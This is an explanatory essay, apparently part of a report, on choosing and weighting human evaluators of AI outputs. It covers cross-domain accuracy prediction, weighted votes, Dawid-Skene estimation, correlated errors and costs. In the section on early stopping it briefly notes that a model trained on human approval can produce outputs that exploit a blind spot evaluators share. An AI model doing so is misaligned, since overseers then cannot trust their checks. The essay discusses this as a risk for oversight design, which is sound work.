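$$\text{alone: } \theta_p - b_i \qquad\qquad \text{with the AI: } \theta_p + h + \kappa_p - b_i$$

Here $\theta_p$ and $b_i$ are solo ability and difficulty, as before. The term $h$ is how much the AI helps on average, and $\kappa_p$ is how much more or less than average it helps person $p$. If $\kappa_p$ is the same for everyone, the people who do best alone will also do best with the AI, and a test of solo ability is enough.

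Suppose Eva has an ability of 1 and Finn an ability of 0, and they answer questions of difficulty 0. Without AI help, Eva is right 73% of the time and Finn 50%. If AI help raises both abilities by 1, they reach 88% and 73%. But if it raises Eva's by 0.5 and Finn's by 1.5, both reach 82%. The narrow spread of scores among people who saw GPT-4's answers in Study 2 looks like this second case.

A high $\kappa_p$ may reflect only reliance on the AI. Researchers can check this by estimating $\kappa_p$ separately for questions the AI gets right and questions it gets wrong. For someone who simply defers to the AI, the value will be high on the first kind and low on the second, while for someone who is good at working with an AI, it will be high on both.

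Estimating these quantities requires many answers from the same people, with and without the AI. Bowman and colleagues collected 100 answers per person in each condition, but the four people they kept for each task are far too few to show how $\kappa_p$ varies or whether it correlates with solo ability. Everyone they kept scored above 71% with the model, so none of them used it very badly. Recchia and colleagues had enough people in Study 2, but those who worked without AI were not the same people as those who saw its answers.

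Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments, in which people and AI systems working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A programmer who judges code better than an AI but medicine worse could therefore improve its verdicts on code and worsen its verdicts on medicine, even while working with it in the same way.

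## Selecting and weighting evaluators

Suppose the company has coding scores for its 200 applicants but needs people to judge medical answers. It has to decide whom to hire and, if several people judge each answer, how much weight to give each person's vote. Both decisions depend on how accurately each person is likely to judge medical answers.

### Predicting accuracy in a new domain

A high score on one test overstates how far ahead a person will be elsewhere. Part of the lead is luck, and part of the rest belongs only to the tested domain. If people differ equally widely in both domains, the best simple prediction is

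$$\hat A_T = \mu_T + \rho\, r\,(x - \mu_1)$$

where $x$ is the person's test score, $\mu_1$ the average score on that test, $r$ its reliability, $\rho$ the cross-domain correlation and $\mu_T$ the average accuracy in the new domain.

If an applicant scores 80% on a 50-question coding test with an average of 70% and a reliability of 0.37, their expected true lead on code is 3.7 points instead of 10. With a correlation of 0.40 between coding and medicine, about 1.5 of those points carry over, so their predicted accuracy is 71.5% in a medical domain where the average is also 70%. The prediction is also imprecise, because knowing the coding score only reduces the standard deviation of an applicant's true medical accuracy from 5 points to about 4.9.

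By the same arithmetic, the 20 top scorers the company would hire from the 200 would average about 84% on the coding test, but their true accuracy would average about 75% on code and 72% on medicine.

Under these assumptions, a 16-question medical test predicts medical accuracy as well as an endlessly long coding test, and a longer medical test predicts it better. The 16-question test has a reliability of 0.16, so its scores correlate with true medical accuracy at √0.16 = 0.40, which is also the highest correlation a perfect coding test could reach. If the company had tested people on another medical task instead of coding, with a correlation of 0.68, the break-even point would be about 72 questions.

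Once the company has a decent medical test, the coding scores add little. Scores on fifty medical questions correlate with true medical accuracy at 0.61, and adding the coding score raises the correlation to 0.63. This fits the small gains that Sun and colleagues got from workers' records on other image tasks. In their simulations of larger pools, adding the earlier records raised the chosen workers' accuracy from 0.720 to 0.785 in a pool of 40 workers, but lowered it slightly, from 0.880 to 0.875, in a pool of 160. The advantage of their full method over simpler ones also shrank as workers answered more gold questions in the new domain, so records from other domains are most useful when such questions are scarce.

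### How much a vote should count

Suppose a medical answer is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and evaluators make their mistakes independently. An evaluator who is right with probability $p$, whichever kind of answer it is, says "flawed" $p/(1-p)$ times as often about a flawed answer as about a sound one. Their verdict should therefore multiply the odds that the answer is flawed by $p/(1-p)$, or divide the odds by that amount if they say "sound". Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

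$$\text{log-odds that the answer is flawed} = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is +1 for a verdict of "flawed" and −1 for "sound", and the panel should choose the verdict that matches the sign of the total. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush with showing in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors if the evaluators' errors are independent and their accuracies are known.

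The weight is 2.20 for an evaluator who is right 90% of the time, 0.41 at 60% and zero at 50%. It takes six evaluators at 60% to outvote one at 90%. On a panel of three with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, the first evaluator's weight exceeds the other two combined, so the best rule is to follow the first and ignore the others. This rule is right 90% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a majority vote.

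Now suppose the panel moves to a new domain, where the first evaluator may turn out to be no better than the others. If all three are right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time and following the first evaluator only 60%. Let $q$ be the chance that the first evaluator's skill transfers in full, with no transfer otherwise. Following them pays if

$$0.9q + 0.6(1-q) > 0.792q + 0.648(1-q)$$

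which means that $q$ has to exceed about 31%. This threshold is fairly low because following the expert gains 10.8 points if the skill transfers and loses only 4.8 if it doesn't.

The log-odds rule gives the same answer. When $q$ is 31%, the first evaluator's expected accuracy in the new domain is about 69%, which gives a weight of 0.81, equal to the other two evaluators' weights combined. So the company can calculate each person's weight from their predicted accuracy in the new domain, and should not reuse the weights that were right for code.

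Putting raw test scores into the formula works badly because someone who gets 10 out of 10 would have infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich point out that when accuracies have to be estimated, no rule is best for every possible set of true accuracies. For very short tests, they analyze a cautious weight, the observed accuracy minus one half. This weight is never infinite, but it can't take full advantage of one outstanding evaluator.

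Another option is to shrink the scores toward the average before calculating weights. If true accuracies average 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points, a perfect score on ten questions raises an evaluator's predicted accuracy only to about 73%. That evaluator's weight is then 1.01, compared with 0.85 for an average evaluator.

Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, developed a statistical test for whether people's track records are long enough to justify weighting their judgments unequally. They applied it to economists' forecasts collected by the European Central Bank. For inflation, 32 past forecasts per person seemed to be enough to trust the estimated weights over a simple average. For unemployment, it usually took 48. But the researchers left out the crisis years 2008 and 2009, so these numbers describe forecasters working under fairly ordinary conditions.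 They may not hold for evaluators who move from code to medicine, which is arguably a bigger change than a recession.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate people's error rates without gold questions. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they developed it to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers.

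It may seem impossible to grade people without an answer key, but patterns of agreement contain a surprising amount of information when errors are independent. If evaluators $i$ and $j$ agree on a share $a_{ij}$ of yes/no questions, then

$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

In the panel of three, the first evaluator agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and those two agree with each other 52% of the time. Only two sets of accuracies produce this pattern: 90%, 60% and 60%, or the mirror image of 10%, 40% and 40%. If we assume that people are usually right, we have recovered everyone's accuracy. (It takes thousands of questions to measure such small differences in agreement.)

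The method gets there by repeated guessing:

1. Guess the right verdict on each output, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as an answer key and calculate each evaluator's error rates, separately for flawed and sound outputs. A table of these rates is called a *confusion matrix*.
3. Recalculate the probability that each output is flawed, giving each verdict the weight that the error rates justify.
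4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For the panel of three, the majority vote gives an answer key that is right 79% of the time. The first evaluator scores 82% against this key, and the other two score 76% each. The method then uses the recalculated probabilities to calculate the next set of scores. With unlimited data, it starts choosing the first evaluator's answer over that of the other two on the sixth repetition.

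*Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) gives a version of the procedure that picks the single most probable label at each step instead of keeping probabilities. Starting from those first scores, this version would keep returning the majority's verdicts, because two evaluators at 76% still outweigh one at 82%. The full method finds only a locally best fit, as *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) notes, so a poor starting guess can lead to a poor result there too.

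*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states that the model assumes evaluators' errors are independent given the true label and that each evaluator behaves the same way throughout.

Shared errors violate the first assumption. In the earlier example, four of the five evaluators approved the same 20 flawed answers, so the majority vote makes the only fully accurate evaluator look like the worst. The next repetition gives the other four even more influence and leaves the result unchanged. Collecting more answers of the same kind from the same people would only increase the confidence the method assigns to the wrong result.

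The second assumption, which in effect says that accuracy transfers perfectly, fails when evaluators work across several domains. Suppose 80% of the outputs are code and 20% are medical answers, and the evaluators are the programmers and nurses from the earlier example, who average 80% accuracy in their own field and 60% in the other. Across all outputs, a programmer is right 76% of the time and a nurse 64%. Even if the method estimates these averages correctly, it will give a programmer's verdict on a medical answer twice the weight of a nurse's, when the nurse's should count about 3.4 times as much as the programmer's.

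### A separate accuracy for each topic

The obvious fix is to estimate a separate accuracy for each person on each topic. The survey of task assignment by Hettiachchi and colleagues mentions a method that infers the right answers while allowing each person's accuracy to vary by topic. *Unsupervised Rank Aggregation with Domain-Specific Expertise* takes the same approach to rankings, and gives the example of people ranking conference submissions in English and French. A judge who speaks only French and doesn't know the field might produce mediocre rankings of the French papers by looking for keywords, and rank the English ones at random.

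This takes a lot of data. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) explains that the simplest model has one number to estimate per worker, and a yes/no model with separate error rates for each true answer has two. With seven possible labels, a full confusion matrix has 42 numbers to estimate per worker, and separate matrices for ten topics would have 420. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) says that even without topics, Dawid and Skene's model can *overfit*, or fit chance patterns as if they were real, and proposes related models to overcome this.

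Gold questions make the problem easier, but they require many judgments. Fifty questions on each of ten topics come to 500 per person, or 100,000 judgments for the 200 applicants, and the differences in scores would still be mostly due to chance at the spread assumed here. A company can ask fewer questions by using a person's record on nine topics to help estimate their accuracy on the tenth, as in Sun and colleagues' model. But then it has to estimate 45 correlations between topics, and with a few dozen workers those estimates will be rough.

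Someone also has to decide what the topics are. A program that calculates drug doses is both code and medicine, and an evaluator's accuracy on it may not be close to their accuracy on either topic.

### Weighted votes in practice

The study closest to the company's problem is *Using cross-domain expertise to aggregate judgments when within-domain expertise is unknown* (2024), by Howe, Martinie and Wilkening, which appears on the University of Melbourne's *Wisdom of Crowds* page. In three experiments, people worked on problems from art, science, sport and a test of emotional intelligence. The researchers then combined the answers using methods that ignored past performance, weighted people by their performance on other questions in the same domain, or weighted them by their performance in a different domain.

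Weighting evaluators by their accuracy in the same domain generally worked best, but weighting them by their accuracy in a different domain was sometimes just as effective. This is encouraging, since art and emotional intelligence seem at least as different from each other as code and medicine.

The two kinds of weighting could tie for several reasons, however. Skill may carry over strongly between the domains, or the record in the home domain may be too short to be much use, as in the example where 16 questions were the break-even point. Weights of any kind may also hardly affect the result, in which case a simple vote would do equally well and the tie would be little evidence about transfer. The comparison with the unweighted vote is therefore the first one for an oversight team to check.

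*Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* (Hasan, Duhaime and Trueblood, 2024) suggests that weighting evaluators' votes often matters little when the panel is large. The researchers used data from a phone app on which 315 people, more than half of them medical students, sorted pictures of skin lesions into seven types. Three quarters of the pictures were training images, and people saw the right answer after sorting each one. The researchers used people's accuracy on these images to weight their votes on 1,511 test images, each with 21 to 25 votes.

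| Whose votes counted, and how | Accuracy | Average accuracy over the seven lesion types |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, equally | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Everyone's, weighted by training accuracy | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Everyone's, weighted by each person's error rates for each type | 79.0% | 78.9% |
| Only the person with the best training accuracy | 78.0% | 69.0% |

The participants averaged about 43% on the test images, with each person counted equally, yet an unweighted vote was more accurate than a single dermatologist, who scored 74.7%. Weighting votes by training accuracy added 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 2.3. More detailed weights did no better than a single weight per person, probably because they need much more data. Counting only the votes of the seven best people gave 80.3%, but Hasan and colleagues chose seven after trying every group size from 1 to 20 on the test images.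 A company that had to choose the size in advance would probably gain a little less.

The last row of the table shows the risk of relying on one top performer. The best person did as well as the whole crowd overall but much worse on the average over lesion types, which gives rare types as much weight as common ones. About 60% of the test images showed ordinary moles, so someone can score well overall while missing many of the rarer lesions. This problem is worse in AI auditing, because serious flaws are usually rare and finding them is the purpose of the audit.

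Both sets of images came from the same domain, so the study tests Premise 1 (that evaluators differ in true accuracy) but not whether those differences carry over to other domains. However, the seven types appeared equally often in the training images but not in the test images, and the weights still worked despite that change.

### Panels that make the same mistakes

These formulas depend most on the assumption that evaluators make mistakes independently, which is probably never quite true of people who read the same text. Suppose there are two pools of evaluators, and every evaluator is right 70% of the time. In the first pool, all mistakes are independent. In the second, half of the mistakes are shared, so everyone is wrong about the same 15% of outputs and makes independent mistakes on the rest.

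| Size of panel | Majority vote, independent mistakes | Majority vote, half of the mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78% | 78% |
| 5 | 84% | 81% |
| 25 | 98% | 85% |

With three people, the difference is barely visible. As the panel grows, independent mistakes cancel out but shared ones remain, so the second pool's accuracy can never exceed 85%.

Unanimity is more misleading than it appears from the table. Three evaluators with independent mistakes all agree on 37% of outputs and are correct on 93% of those. Three from the pool with shared mistakes all agree on 63% of outputs but are correct on only 75% of those. A manager comparing the two panels might well trust the second more because its members agree more often.

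A common way to save money is to collect fewer votes on an item when the first few evaluators agree. Hasan and colleagues suggest doing this for images, since early agreement probably means the image is easy. This is sensible for skin lesions. But when developers have trained a model on human approval, the first few evaluators may all approve an output because it exploits a blind spot they share, and the company would stop checking it after those votes.

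The relationship between the size of a majority and its accuracy doesn't carry over between domains either. Lee and Lee (2017), in *The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions*, compared yes/no decisions from nine domains and found that the relationship took many forms. If an 80% majority is nearly always right about code, the company still doesn't know how often one is right in medicine. Some crowds err systematically in the same direction, so pooling their predictions may not help. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) cites bets on sports results as an example.

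One response is to choose people who are likely to make different mistakes. Huang and colleagues explain that the best weights favor accurate judges and judges whose errors are less correlated with everyone else's. Suppose two physicians score answers on a 100-point scale with a typical error of 10 points, and their errors correlate at 0.8. A pharmacist has a typical error of 12 points, unrelated to theirs. Averaging the two physicians' scores gives a typical error of 9.5 points. Including the pharmacist in an equal-weight average reduces it to 7.5. The best weights, 38% for the pharmacist and 31% for each physician, reduce it only slightly more, to 7.4.

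So the least accurate of the three deserves the largest weight, but the company gets nearly all of the benefit from having the pharmacist on the panel and almost none from fine-tuning the weights. This helps because it is much easier to choose people who are likely to make different errors than to measure exactly how their errors correlate. Hasan and colleagues call modeling such correlations notoriously difficult, and it may require having the same people judge a large shared set of images.

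Another response is to ask evaluators what they expect others to say. The University of Melbourne page lists two earlier studies by the same three researchers on these *meta-predictions*. Suppose 60 of 100 evaluators approve a fluent but flawed answer and expect 90% of the others to approve it too. The 40 who see the flaw know how convincing the answer looks and expect 70% to approve it. The average prediction is 82%, but only 60% approve. More people reject the answer than predicted, which suggests that those who reject it know something the rest don't. The method needs no answer key or track record, but it does need a minority who see the flaw and realize that others will miss it. On a very hard research question, there may be nobody who does.

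### Comparing the costs

The table compares several ways to staff the medical work. Evaluators' accuracy on this work averages 70%, with a true standard deviation of 5 points and a correlation of 0.40 with their accuracy on coding, and they make mistakes independently of one another. The company has 200 applicants, and when it tests them, it hires the 20 who score highest.

| Who judges each medical answer | Cost in judgments | Expected accuracy |
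|---|---|---|
| One untested applicant | One per answer | 70% |
| One of the best 20 on 50 coding questions | 10,000 for the test | 72% |
| One of the best 20 on 16 medical questions | 3,200 for the test | 74% |
| One of the best 20 on 50 medical questions | 10,000 for the test | 75% |
| Three untested applicants, by majority | Two extra per answer | 78% |
| Three of the best 20 on 50 medical questions, by majority | 10,000 for the test, two extra per answer | 85% |

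For jobs of fewer than 5,000 answers, two extra votes per answer cost less than the 50-question test and improve accuracy more. For larger jobs the test is cheaper, since the company pays for it only once. The table leaves out the cost of hiring someone who knows medicine to write the gold questions. The comparison would change if applicants varied more in accuracy or shared most of their mistakes.

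*Screening for diligence* costs the least and is the easiest to reuse, because the same check works for code, medicine and almost anything else. If a fifth of the applicants click at random and the others are right 75% of the time, removing the clickers raises the average from 70% to 75%. A test of ten obvious yes/no questions with a pass mark of nine would let through only about 1% of the clickers. But screening adds little once they are gone, and a language model will pass it too. Qualification tests that are harder than the job may catch more, as in the cattle-image experiment, though there is little evidence for this.

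*Training with feedback* can achieve more than selection when people mainly lack some easily taught fact, such as what a petunia looks like. The company can't test people on the questions it used to train them, so it needs a second set. Hettiachchi and colleagues warn that training can bias people's later answers towards the examples chosen. For instance, evaluators trained on twenty invented citations may become good at finding others like them but pay less attention to wrong doses.

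*Routing*, or sending each output to someone who knows its subject, is probably the best use of expensive evaluators. It depends on recognizing an output's subject, and the difficult outputs are often on the boundary between subjects. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) argues that experts become systematically less reliable outside their own domain because their sense of how much they know doesn't match what they can recall. A cardiologist who receives a question about kidney drugs may answer it confidently instead of passing it on. The paper also cites Tetlock's finding that prominent political experts forecast worse than less famous ones, which is a good reason to route by tested accuracy rather than reputation.

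A company can save experts' time by sending them only the outputs on which cheaper evaluators disagree. But evaluators who make the same mistake can all agree on a wrong answer, so the company should also send experts a random sample of the outputs on which everyone agreed. If the experts reject many of those, the evaluators share a blind spot that the company could not have found from their votes alone.

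*Varied panels* cost more for every output, and how much more depends on how long each judgment takes. The app in Hasan and colleagues' study paid $1,750 in prizes for 143,209 labels, or about 1.2 cents each, so the eight votes that matched a dermatologist cost ten cents per image. People took 8.5 seconds per image on average, which works out to roughly $5 an hour, and many of them were students who wanted the practice. At the same hourly rate, eight people spending two minutes each on a medical answer would cost about $1.40, and eight people spending a day each on a research plan would cost over $300. The research plan would probably cost more than that, because people qualified to judge it are unlikely to work for $5 an hour.

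Panels can also discuss their answers. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe a procedure in which workers assess an item, justify their answer and then reconsider it. They report that it improved accuracy by 20% over a majority vote on annotation tasks. Small-group discussion after AI debates made no measurable difference, so the benefit seems to depend on the task.

### When a filter removes a viewpoint

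Any rule for selecting or weighting evaluators can also change how much different values count. Suppose half of the 200 applicants think a chatbot should explain how to do a five-day fast to adults who accept the risk, and half think it shouldn't. The company gives everyone a medical test in English. If 30% of the first group pass but only 15% of the second, perhaps because more people in the second group speak English as a second language, two thirds of the evaluators it hires will favor giving the advice. This can happen even if the test has no questions about values and its answer key is correct.

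Methods that learn from agreement can do this more directly. If people split 70 to 30 along the same lines on a series of value questions, Dawid and Skene's procedure treats the majority's answers as correct, scores the minority as inaccurate and reduces their weight. This makes the majority's view look like a near-certain fact and the minority's answers look like repeated errors. Training can have a similar effect if the examples present one side of a dispute as the correct answer.

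The natural reply is to filter evaluators by accuracy only on questions that have correct answers, such as whether a fast could injure someone with diabetes. Being good at medicine doesn't entitle an evaluator to more weight on whether adults should get advice about fasting despite the risk.

This reply is right about weights, but it doesn't quite solve the problem of whom to hire. If the 20 people who passed the medical test also answer the value questions, that test has already shaped the result, even if their votes count equally. The company would need a second group for those questions, chosen to represent the people who will use the system and screened only for whether they read the material. Even that screening can go wrong if, for example, a strict time limit removes slow readers along with careless ones, so the company should compare who applied with who remained.
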